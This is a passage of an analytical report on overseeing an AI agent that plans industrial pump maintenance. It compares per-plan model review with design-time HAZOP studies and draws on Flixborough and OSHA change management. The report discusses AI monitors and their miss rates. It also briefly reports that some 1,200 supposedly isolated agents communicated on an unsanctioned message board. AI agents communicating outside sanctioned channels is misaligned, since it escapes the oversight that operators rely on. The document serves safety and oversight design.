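Confidence doesn't reliably expose a shared mistake. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all answered six of 46 questions wrongly, and the models tended to be confident in mistakes shared across the companies. Asking both a question and its opposite works better. For example, an owner could ask each reviewer whether pump 18 is protected during step three and, separately, whether it is unprotected. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the mistakes that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It can't detect a shared mistake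 if both models give consistent but wrong answers to the two questions.

How the owner combines the reviews also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, though some of that is luck because the test was multiple-choice. Hazard reviewers don't have to vote. If one of them notices the hose, the owner can pause the plan even if fourteen others don't mention it. Pooling the findings this way produces more false alarms, because it includes every reviewer's invalid findings.

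Another option is to combine a language model with a different kind of check. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a validator for a toy world of stacked blocks that rejects every invalid plan GPT-4 writes. Such a validator doesn't share the language model's biases, but both will still approve pump 17's plan if neither has a record of the hose.

The planner's explanation can also pass an error on to the reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools before the auto mode check reads the record, because including them made the check worse at catching overeager actions. For the pumps, an owner could show the reviewer the seven steps and the plant's records, but not the planner's reasons for thinking the job is safe.

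Human review would have added little in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's model allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Adding their refusals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The two sets of misses were only weakly correlated (about 0.09), but the testers missed so many commands that their independence hardly helped.

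### Do human teams keep their depth?

Those testers worked alone, clicking through prompts, which is very different from discussing a plant with colleagues. But an expert team's performance also varies, because people tire in long HAZOP meetings too. Bridges and Massello estimate that a traditional study takes about 2.7 staff-hours for each accident scenario it finds and that their faster method takes about one, so a slower team isn't necessarily more thorough.

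The evidence about fatigue is stronger for simple approvals than for hazard studies. When approving commands, the testers refused fewer dangerous ones as a session went on. A HAZOP team takes breaks, and its members can notice what a tired colleague has missed, so its decline could be much smaller. Teams may also have good reasons to speed up, since by the third day they know the plant, and the twentieth pump may have the same hazards as the first.

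Researchers could separate these effects by hiding a few known hazards throughout the equipment and having two teams study it in opposite orders. If each team found fewer of these in the parts it studied last, tiredness or haste would be the likely cause. If both teams worked faster towards the end but found just as many, the extra speed would be harmless.

Experts also disagree with one another. The two engineers who reviewed each case for Wu and colleagues agreed about 90% of the time, far more often than the models did. But the engineers were reviewing existing assessments, and they might have agreed less if each had written their own.

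### Would faster models close the gap?

A model ten times as fast could finish the six-minute review of pump 17's plan in 36 seconds, which would be useful, but the review would be no deeper. The speed would add depth only if the owner used it to do more work on each plan, such as comparing all 1,176 pairs of deviations. Even then, more reasoning doesn't always reduce misses, and auto mode's slower second stage increases them. The gap between models and expert teams therefore seems to depend less on speed than on following causes, judging what the findings imply and having the right facts. Newer models may well close much of this gap by being better at the first two.

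To find out how deep a quick analysis goes, researchers could extend the experiment by limiting the analysis to a second, a minute and an hour. Two expert teams would first list each plan's hazards separately, and the overlap between their lists would give an estimate of how many hazards both missed. If one team found 40 hazards and the other 35, with 28 in common, the estimated total would be 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. Together they would have found 47, so both would have missed about three. The true number missed would probably be higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook similar hazards.

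The researchers would then change the time limit, the model, or the records available to it, one at a time. They would score long causal chains and interactions separately from simple hazards, and have engineers judge every finding that neither team had listed. If an old model given an hour found the same long chains as a new model given a minute, faster computing would be enough. If only the new model found them, the owner would need a more capable reviewer.

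## What each approach fails to cover

A run-time analysis of pump 17's plan covers only that plan, however deep the analysis is. A design-time study covers every plan the agent could write, but the team can look closely at only a few of the possible combinations of actions. The two approaches therefore miss different dangers, and both miss some of the same ones.

### Counting the combinations

The pump agent's forty action types form 40 × 40 = 1,600 ordered pairs, and a team could review them all. At 15 to 20 items an hour, the rate Bridges and Massello report for deviations, the review would take 80 to 107 hours, or three to five weeks of meetings. Reviewing pairs is enough to find that nobody should remove a relief valve and then restart the pump.

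Longer sequences soon become too numerous to analyze. The 64,000 sequences of three would take at least two and a half years at five hours of meetings a day, and the roughly 4.1 billion sequences of six would take more than 160,000 years.

Some dangers arise only from three actions together. Suppose a tank has two vents, and either one can keep the pressure down while the tank fills. Closing both vents is safe if the tank stays idle, and filling it is safe with one vent closed. Closing both and then filling it can burst the tank. A team working through a list of pairs of actions may well think of filling when it studies the two closed vents, but the list doesn't prompt it to.

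The team can shorten the work if it groups actions by effect. "Remove a relief valve" and "switch off an alarm" both take away a protection, while "restart" and "heat" both add energy. Eight such groups form 64 pairs and 512 sequences of three, which would take 26 to 34 hours to analyze, but they still form 262,144 sequences of six.

A better method is to ignore the history of a plan and consider only the state that its earlier steps leave behind. Suppose six yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether a vent is open. They combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so with eight groups of actions there are 64 × 8 = 512 cases. For each case, the team checks that

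if state s is safe and the rules allow action a in s, then the state after a is safe

If this holds in all 512 cases and the plant starts in a safe state, every permitted sequence of any length is safe, because each step starts in the safe state where the last one ended. The team therefore doesn't need to read any of the 4.1 billion six-step sequences to cover them all.

Two actions belong in the same group only if replacing one with the other never makes a safe plan dangerous, and the team can test this only against dangers it has thought of. For example, removing a relief valve and switching off an alarm both take away a protection, but only removing the valve leaves a hole in the pipework. Grouping also hides amounts, such as whether a pump drains for two minutes or twenty. If the six conditions don't include the hose between pumps 17 and 18, none of the 512 cases will cover it.

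HAZOP teams face the same choice. Some companies combine pipes and large vessels into "super nodes" to speed up a study, but the consultancy Primatech warns that teams may then miss scenarios. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operators by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, found that operators tended to study one of several similar installations and treat that as sufficient. Rushton and colleagues point out that even a small or subtle difference between installations can matter. Such a difference could make a template that is safe for pump 17 dangerous for pump 18.

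### How much do HAZOP teams miss?

Teams also miss hazards in the combinations they do review. According to Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, Paul Baybutt argued in 2015 that the method's apparent structure creates a deceptive sense of security, and that deviations that occur together or repeatedly are difficult to handle. *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) also cites Baybutt on complacent participants and neglected afterthoughts. Another common fault is tracing a hazard only part of the way. The first two items on a list of ten common misses from AIChE are stopping the analysis at excess pressure and overlooking where a relief valve discharges.

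Researchers can find out how much analysts miss by comparing their methods with real accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors a plant-wide analysis would have identified, using HAZOP and three other methods. The overall share was 55%: 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors, and 33% of management and information factors. Maintenance errors were among the hardest to identify, which is a concern for an agent that plans maintenance.

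These figures are for the four methods together, and nobody had carried out the analyses. A factor may also look easier to foresee once it has caused an accident, so the true shares could be lower.

A team can miss a factor and still prevent the accident. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* reports an average of five issues per incident across 68 incidents investigated by the CSB. If an accident has five contributing factors and a team has an independent 55% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 98% of the time but all five only 5% of the time. Misses probably tend to occur together, which would lower the first figure and raise the second. Finding one factor may be enough to prevent the accident, provided the team realises how serious it is.

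Two competent teams can also produce different lists. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The overlap suggests a total of about 47 hazards (40 × 41 / 35), so each contractor had found about 86% of them, or less if both tended to overlook the same hazards. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

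Caseley and colleagues also quote older results from Suokas, in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that came up anywhere in the experiment, but only 71% of those in accident reports. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas attributes omissions partly to the fact that such methods prompt people to have ideas and don't work through every possibility by a fixed procedure. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies made after accidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

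Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, is much more positive. In its experience, well-run studies find nearly all major accident scenarios, and they usually miss the rest because the client didn't agree to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The consultancy has an interest in this conclusion, but Rushton and colleagues also found that operators covered these activities unevenly.

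The consultancy puts 70 to 80% of major accidents in non-routine work, but Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) found in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* that about 75% of 79 incidents happened during normal operation. More than half of those incidents were less severe, such as overfilled tanks, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues also didn't adjust for the time plants spend in each mode. If the plants ran normally 95% of the time, incidents would have been about six times as frequent per hour during the other 5%.

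A design team therefore probably foresees between 50% and 90% of the dangers, and the lower end seems more likely for maintenance. In the layered approach, if the pump team foresees 55% of the dangers instead of the 90% assumed earlier, the same software misses 46 of every 100 dangerous plans instead of 11.

### Safe plans that conflict

Per-plan analysis can miss a danger even if every review is perfect. Suppose plan A removes pump 17's relief valve and plan B starts pump 18. At ten o'clock, plan A passes review because pump 18 is off, and plan B passes because the relief valve is in place. At half past ten, a fitter removes the valve and pump 18 starts, so the pump runs while the valve is missing.

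The agent's 2,000 daily plans form 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. The steps of two seven-step plans can interleave in 14! / (7! × 7!) = 3,432 orders, and perhaps only a few of those are dangerous. At $2 a review, having a model review each pair once would cost about $4 million a day.

Keeping a shared record of work in progress takes far less effort. Each plan lists the equipment it affects and the conditions it relies on, and software compares this list with those of the plans already under way. About 417 other plans are in progress whenever a new one arrives, so the software makes about 833,000 comparisons a day.

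Even if only one comparison in 1,000 finds equipment in common, the owner still has 833 possible conflicts a day to examine, about 20 times the 42 plans that the quick check stops. To reduce this number, each plan must list how each item will be used, because two crews can safely read the same gauge. The record must also include jobs that people start themselves and the state that finished jobs leave behind. On Piper Alpha, both permits existed, but nothing linked the missing valve to the pump.

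Locks can prevent many of the remaining conflicts. Before its review, plan A reserves the relief valve and every pump the valve protects, and it keeps them reserved until the valve is back. Plan B has to wait until then. If plan A took the lock only after its review, pump 18 could start between the review and the lock.

Two plans can also block each other if one holds pump 17 and waits for pump 18 while the other does the reverse. Programmers prevent this by making every plan reserve equipment in the same order, such as by number. But a plan can lock only recorded connections, so an unlogged hose is missing from the record and can't be locked either.

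Agents may also interact in ways that no plan mentions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Small effects that add up

Suppose a rule lets each plan change a pump's speed by up to 2%. Over two months, thirty plans each raise pump 17's speed by 1%, for sensible reasons. The pump then runs at 1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35 times its original speed, although every plan stayed within the limit. Measuring each change from the speed the designers chose, rather than from the speed before that plan, would prevent this.

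Other effects add up across plans, so they need a budget. If 60 plans a day each drain five litres of solvent into an empty 10,000-litre waste tank, the tank will be full after 2,000 plans, or about 33 days. Software can keep a running total and stop a plan that would overfill the tank. Rewriting that plan won't help much, because it drains no more solvent than the earlier ones did, and somebody has to empty the tank. Emptying the tank resets the waste budget, but a budget for metal fatigue resets only when someone replaces the part.

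Budgets work only for quantities that somebody has chosen to count. Suppose pump 17's seals normally last a year, but the agent has replaced three in three months. Each plan correctly replaced a worn seal, but something, perhaps a bent shaft, is wearing the seals out. Similarly, the calendar agent could reveal a medical appointment through several emails, each of which discloses too little to matter by itself.

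A periodic review of all the plans together could find the trouble with the seals. If seals failed at random once a year on average, the chance of three or more failures on one pump in three months would be about 0.2%. In a plant with 100 pumps, this would happen by chance about once every 14 months, which is rare enough that an engineer should inspect the shaft. But the more patterns the reviewers look for, the more coincidences they will find. If they test 1,000 combinations of pump and fault at the same threshold, about two will look suspicious every quarter by chance. The review also comes late, after pump 17 has already damaged three seals.

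### Actions outside the analysed set

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For an agent, the design team also needs to record which actions it studied and under what conditions, so that software can detect an action nobody has analysed.

A new tool is easy to recognise because its name isn't on the list, but a new use of an old tool is harder to spot. For example, the agent might restart a pump five times in a row to clear a blockage, which could overheat the motor. "Restart" is on the list, so the check will flag this only if the team also set a limit on how often a pump may restart. Code that the agent writes itself is harder still to check, because one step, "run this script", can contain thousands of actions, and no general method can predict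 what every program will do.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's plans, or 20 a day, include something outside the analysed set. The owner has three main options, with these costs under the earlier assumptions:

| Response | Daily cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the plan | 20 jobs to postpone or do another way | People may do the job themselves with less analysis |
| Escalate it to people | 30 person-hours | Urgent jobs wait, and reviewers tire |
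| Have a model analyse it on the spot | $40, and about six minutes per plan | The model may know too little about the new action |

Refusal makes most sense if the action is irreversible or the agent can do the job in a familiar way. On-the-spot analysis is more reasonable if someone can first try the action on a copy of the system, or can easily undo it. There is little evidence that software can find the hazards of an unfamiliar action by itself. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from one automated system from around 2000 were correct and useful. The language models that Lee and colleagues tested did little better, at 19 to 37%.

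If the agent will use a new tool repeatedly, it is probably best to escalate the first few plans and then add the tool to the design-time study. A forty-first action type adds seven deviations and 41² − 40² = 81 ordered pairs. At 15 to 20 items an hour, a team would take four and a half to six hours to cover those 88 items. For six people, that is about as much work as 20 deep reviews, so the extra study saves labour if the agent uses the tool more than about 20 times.

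Designers can also bring much of the agent's code back inside the analysed set by running each script in a sandbox, where it can affect the plant only through the forty action types, and checking each action when the script requests it. The check then no longer has to predict what the script will do. But it may stop a script halfway through a job, with one valve open and another still closed, so the designers need a safe fallback for that case.

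### Shared gaps

Per-plan analysis fills several of the gaps in a design-time study. A reviewer considers one sequence instead of 4.1 billion, and can see the actual draining time and today's connections, which were not visible in the design team's groups. The reviewer may also notice that the agent is using "restart" for a new purpose.

The design team can fit a second vent that stays open, and can set up the shared record, locks and budgets before the first plan arrives. But if the team studies templates one at a time, it will miss conflicts between plans and accumulated effects, just as a reviewer of individual plans does. To find those, someone has to analyse the whole stream of plans as a single system.

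Both approaches can miss hazards when the information they rely on is incomplete. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, reproduce a list of 17 reasons why a HAZOP can fail, several with examples from CSB investigations. In one example, the drawings omitted an emergency power supply, so the HAZOP team lacked information about the hazards of using it to transfer oleum, a highly corrosive acid. A reviewer who relied on the same drawings on the day of the transfer would have lacked that information too.

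Pasman and Rogers distinguish between scenarios that a team overlooks but other people know about and scenarios that nobody knows about. The hose is the first kind, because the fitters who connected it knew it was there. Both the design team and the reviewer can overlook fewer such scenarios by asking the people who do the work and searching accident databases. Suokas and Pyy recommend systematically collecting operating experience to complement the analysis done during design.

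If nobody knows of a danger, neither analysis is likely to find it. The owner can still limit the harm without knowing the cause, for instance by keeping people away from running pumps and storing smaller amounts of flammable liquid nearby.

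## How long does a design-time analysis stay valid?

Suppose the pump team finishes its HAZOP in January. By June, the fitters have connected a hose between pumps 17 and 18, and the agent runs on a newer model. Some of the study's 280 rows, unchanged since January, may no longer be true.

A hazard analysis holds for a particular design and set of assumptions. It can go out of date because somebody changes the design, for instance by giving the agent a new tool. The surroundings can also change and make an assumption false, as when a neighbouring unit starts to store flammable liquid. Experience can also show that an assumption, and therefore the analysis, was wrong from the start, as when a near miss reveals that fitters often forget to log hoses.

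### Flixborough, June 1974

The Flixborough works, near Scunthorpe in England, made a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, flowed through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On 1 June 1974 an explosion there killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, traces the explosion to a change that staff had made two months earlier.

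On 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, which had a crack about six feet long. At a meeting the next day, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. Only one person there was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other reactors. Everyone saw the connection as a routine plumbing job, and nobody noticed that the two ends of the pipe would be at different heights.

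The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of this kind could withstand the pressure. They then built one with two bends, because the openings were at different heights, and fitted it between two flexible joints called bellows. Pressure in a bent pipe tends to turn it, and this pushed the bellows sideways, a load their manufacturer had not designed them to withstand. A thrust of about 38 tonnes could also buckle the pipe at its bends. Nobody calculated either effect. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody consulted the manufacturer's guide, which would have shown that the arrangement was unsafe. The plant was running again by four in the morning on 1 April.

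The change also made an old conclusion about the plant false. During start-up, some operators let the pressure rise slightly above its working level before releasing it. The inquiry stresses that this was safe in the original plant, because safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm². Those valves were unchanged, but staff had tested the new pipe only to 9 kg/cm². A test to the relevant British Standard, at more than 11 kg/cm², would almost certainly have broken the pipe and prevented the disaster. The explosion destroyed the last shift's records, so nobody knows the exact pressure at the end. But if the operators did what their colleagues had done that morning, they were following all the rules they knew.

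Two months without trouble was little evidence that the pipe was safe. One witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody thought anything was wrong. The inquiry concluded that the pipe and bellows failed in a single stage. A summary by The National Archives mentions that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have come first. The inquiry rejected this theory because it required a long series of unlikely events, which the inquiry compared to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another.

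The staff had changed too. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not found a successor. No mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to insist on a proper design. According to the Department of Employment's inquiry, such a person would have demanded an inspection of the other reactors, and the delay of several days would probably have given someone time to notice the problems with the pipe. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that US rules can also require a safety review of staffing changes. For the pump agent, such a change could be the departure of the only engineer who knows why each rule exists.

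### Management of change

Management of change is a procedure for reviewing the safety of a modification before anyone makes it. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it at sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, under a standard known as 29 CFR 1910.119. The text is in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the company must consider:

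- the technical basis for it;
- its effect on safety and health;
- what has to change in the operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who must authorise it.

The company must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects before the process restarts, and update its drawings and procedures.

The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the standard defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Fitting pump 17 with a new seal of the specified type needs no review. Fitting a seal made of a different material probably does, even if it fits. At Flixborough, such a review would have started with the question of why a 20-inch bent pipe should be able to replace a reactor and two 28-inch connections.

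Under guidance attached to the standard, changes include revisions to computer programs, new alarm settings and any operation outside the established limits on pressure, temperature or flow. Temporary changes also count. The guidance says they have caused a number of catastrophes and calls for a time limit on each one. A checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a full hazard evaluation.

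The hose between pumps 17 and 18 is a temporary change, so this standard would have required someone to review it before the fitters connected it. That may be the best time to discover the shared relief valve, because the fitters are at the pumps and have not yet connected the hose.

Companies must also update and revalidate the whole hazard analysis at least every five years, using a team with the same expertise as the original one. This gives them a chance to catch unreported changes and small changes that have added up. The analysis can still be out of date within a week if someone modifies the plant without a review.

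These requirements remain in force after two years of attempts to rewrite the surrounding rules. In September 2025, OSHA moved its planned revision of the standard to its long-term list, as J. J. Keller reported in *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project is still on that list in 2026, according to the law firm Orr & Reno, so OSHA expects to take no new action on it within 12 months.

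The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel programme covering about 11,500 facilities. Its 1996 rules for the most closely regulated processes took their hazard analysis requirements from OSHA's standard, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw most of the accident prevention measures it had added in 2024. Under the proposal, existing plants would no longer have to evaluate safer technologies, and companies would no longer have to record why they declined certain recommendations from a hazard analysis. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*, which describes these changes, lists none to the five-year limit or management of change. Beveridge & Diamond expected a final rule in late 2026. In California, by contrast, a state board rejected changes to the state's refinery rules in September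 and kept the existing hazard reviews, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026).

### What inspectors found

Companies often fail to follow these rules. In 2007 OSHA began a programme of refinery inspections, because refineries had had more fatal or catastrophic chemical releases since 1992 than any other industry. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) lists hazard analysis and management of change among the five parts of the standard that its inspectors cited most often.

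Inspectors found refineries that had installed a bypass around a control valve, changed an alarm setting or altered how often they inspected pipes, all without a review. Some had used a shed or break area as a temporary control room. Others had no time limit for temporary changes, or ignored the one they had. Many had inaccurate or outdated piping drawings, which OSHA treats as a possible sign of problems with management of change. Such drawings also undermine the next hazard analysis, since the team will be working from drawings that don't match the current plant.

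One of the most common failures in hazard analysis was leaving the team's recommendations unresolved, in many cases for more than five years. One team had recommended finding out whether a relief system could handle higher production. If a company counts such a recommendation as a safeguard before anyone has acted on it, the study is already wrong when it is finished.

OSHA's report shows which mistakes recur in an industry with trained staff and a legal duty to avoid them. It doesn't show what share of changes go unreviewed, because OSHA doesn't say how many citations it issued or how many changes its inspectors examined. An AI agent's owner has no obvious reason to expect a better record, particularly since one person can change software in a few seconds.

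### What counts as a change to an AI agent?

A part is a replacement in kind only if it meets the specification of the part it replaces. Engineers can specify a seal by its size, material and pressure rating, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for a language model. A new version may score higher on every test and still put the steps of a plan in an order that the old one never used. An owner should therefore treat a new model as a change, even if the provider calls it a minor update.

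The table suggests triggers for reviewing the pump agent's hazard analysis.

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How the agent orders steps and handles missing facts | Record the exact version with every plan; repeat a fixed set of tasks daily, in case the provider alters the model under the same name |
| New tool | The list of forty action types | Have software compare the agent's tools with the list and block any others |
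| Changed permissions or prompt | Limits and instructions that the team counted as safeguards | Store a digital fingerprint of the settings and compare it before each run |
| New user group | What people ask for, and which mistakes they would notice | Watch for new accounts, sites and languages, and for unfamiliar kinds of request |
| Drift in the plans | How often each action occurs, and in which combinations | Compare the counts with those from the time of the study |
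| Near miss | Any assumption that the event contradicts | Collect fitters' reports, abandoned jobs and plans that a reviewer stopped for an unlisted danger |

Most of these are easy to detect because somebody deliberately changes a file, but drift is harder to detect. If 60 of the 2,000 daily plans normally remove a relief valve, the count will usually vary by chance between about 45 and 75, so a day with 90 would stand out. A lasting rise to 63 would not be noticeable on any single day but would add nearly 1,100 removals over a year, so software should also compare monthly and yearly totals. An overhaul would also raise the count, for good reasons, so someone has to investigate the cause before ordering a new study.

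A near miss is the most informative trigger for reviewing a hazard analysis, but also the most likely to go unreported. A fitter who notices that pump 18 has no relief valve may refit the valve without telling anyone. The OSHA standard requires companies to investigate incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, but someone has to report them first.

### Monthly updates and a three-week study

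Suppose the agent's provider releases a new model every 30 days, and the owner installs it at once. The pump study takes 15 working days, or 21 calendar days. If each new model requires a complete new study, the share of the time in which the agent has a valid one is

1 − L / T = 1 − 21 / 30 = 30%

where L is the length of the study and T is the time between updates. Each month, the agent would write 42,000 plans before the team had finished. A HAZOP of a large process can take up to eleven weeks, and by the end of one that long, the provider would have released two more models. The team would never catch up.

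The owner could instead keep the old model until the team has studied the new one. Every plan would then come from an analysed model, but that model would always be between three and seven weeks old. This delay is often acceptable, though less so if the new version fixes a dangerous fault. Twelve studies a year would take 6,480 person-hours and cost about $390,000 at the $60 an hour assumed earlier.

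Repeating the whole analysis for each new model would waste most of the work, because much of the analysis doesn't depend on the model. Restarting a pump without its relief valve can burst a pipe no matter who wrote the plan, and a switch that cuts the power works equally well against every version. Other rows in the analysis do depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, the team may have accepted a weak safeguard because the agent always asked the control room when the log was incomplete, but a new model might guess instead of asking.

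If the team marks such rows during the original study, it can go straight to them after an update. With 40 marked rows out of 280, the meeting would take two to three hours. The owner could also give the new model the 2,000 tasks from a past day and compare its plans with the old ones, without carrying out the new plans. If one in 1,000 of the new model's plans is dangerous, there is an 86% chance that the 2,000 plans will include at least one dangerous plan. The whole review might take two days instead of three weeks.

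The weak point is the decision about what to review. The people at Flixborough decided that a pipe didn't need a hazard analysis. If a team wrongly marks a row as independent of the model, it will skip that row after every update, so somebody outside the team should check the marks, and the team should mark doubtful rows as dependent.

### When must an AI assessment be redone?

Several existing rules for AI contain triggers like those in the table. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code from July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to update their safety report when they have grounds to think its reasoning no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If the developer makes the change deliberately, the update has to come before the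 release. The code also calls for an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. The chemical industry similarly combines change reviews with a fixed deadline, but its deadline is five years.

Developers have also set their own triggers for reassessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in training and use had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement, covering new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpected capabilities, and changes in deployment that made an earlier report inapplicable. Numerical triggers leave less room for dispute, but they can miss a small update that matters.

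All of these rules mainly cover catastrophic risks from the model itself, such as help with making weapons. They don't require a developer to learn anything about relief valves, so the pump agent's owner still has to do the plant's own review.

US medical regulation offers a way to handle frequent updates. A December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer uses this plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, a manufacturer might retrain scan-reading software on images from more hospitals and release the new version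 only if it passes tests fixed in advance. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Such a plan is a design-time analysis of future changes. For the pump agent, the design team could approve in advance any new model that keeps the same forty action types, permissions and prompt, passes the replay of 2,000 tasks, and comes with a way to switch back. A forty-first action type would be outside the plan and go to the full team. This works only for changes the team can describe beforehand, and a language model may change in ways its developer didn't intend.

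### Does per-plan analysis go stale?

The facts in a review made minutes before approval are largely up to date, but they soon expire, which is why a permit to work may last only one shift.

Each run-time review uses current facts, but it also relies on rules, a prompt and often a risk model that people prepared much earlier. For its self-driving car, the Vanderbilt team estimated each barrier's chance of failure from simulated drives with one particular neural network. If engineers retrained the network, the software would keep using the old network's failure rates. Citigroup's check on price movements used current prices but a threshold dating from the start of the pandemic. US brokers must review their controls at least once a year. If they reviewed them only once a year, an agent with monthly model updates would go through twelve models between reviews.

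The reviewer may also be a language model, and replacing it is a change too. Suppose the old version misses 5% of dangerous plans and the new one misses 10%. The new version would then miss about 36 more of the pump agent's 730 dangerous plans each year. An owner who tested each version on a separate set of 200 planted plans would have about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and would need about 430 plans per version for an 80% chance. Testing both versions on the same plans would reduce that number, because the owner could look directly at the plans on which they disagree.

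A new planner can also make an unchanged reviewer less effective. If the owner tuned the reviewer on the old planner's mistakes, such as steps in the wrong order, it may be poor at spotting the new planner's mistakes. The owner should therefore repeat the test whenever either model changes, using plans written by the current planner.

How quickly a design-time analysis goes out of date is an open question that an experiment could help answer. Researchers would freeze a design-time study, its rules and a copy of the reviewer. Every month, experts would examine new plans from the working plant in depth and list the dangers, and the researchers would count how many the frozen study had foreseen and how many the frozen reviewer caught. With 250 dangers in each round, the estimates would be accurate to within about five percentage points. If the share of dangers the study had foreseen fell from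 90% to 80% in six months, software that enforced its rules almost perfectly would miss 21 of every 100 dangerous plans instead of 11. The researchers should also record why the study missed each danger, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a new hose introduced the danger, the plant needs better management of change. If a new model did, it needs more frequent reviews, and if the danger was already present when the study was done, it needs a better study.

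Chemical companies may already have records that would help show how long an analysis stays valid, because the OSHA standard requires them to keep every hazard analysis and revalidation for the life of the process. Researchers could compare each study with the one done five years later and identify which of the new hazards were caused by changes to the plant and which the first team had overlooked.
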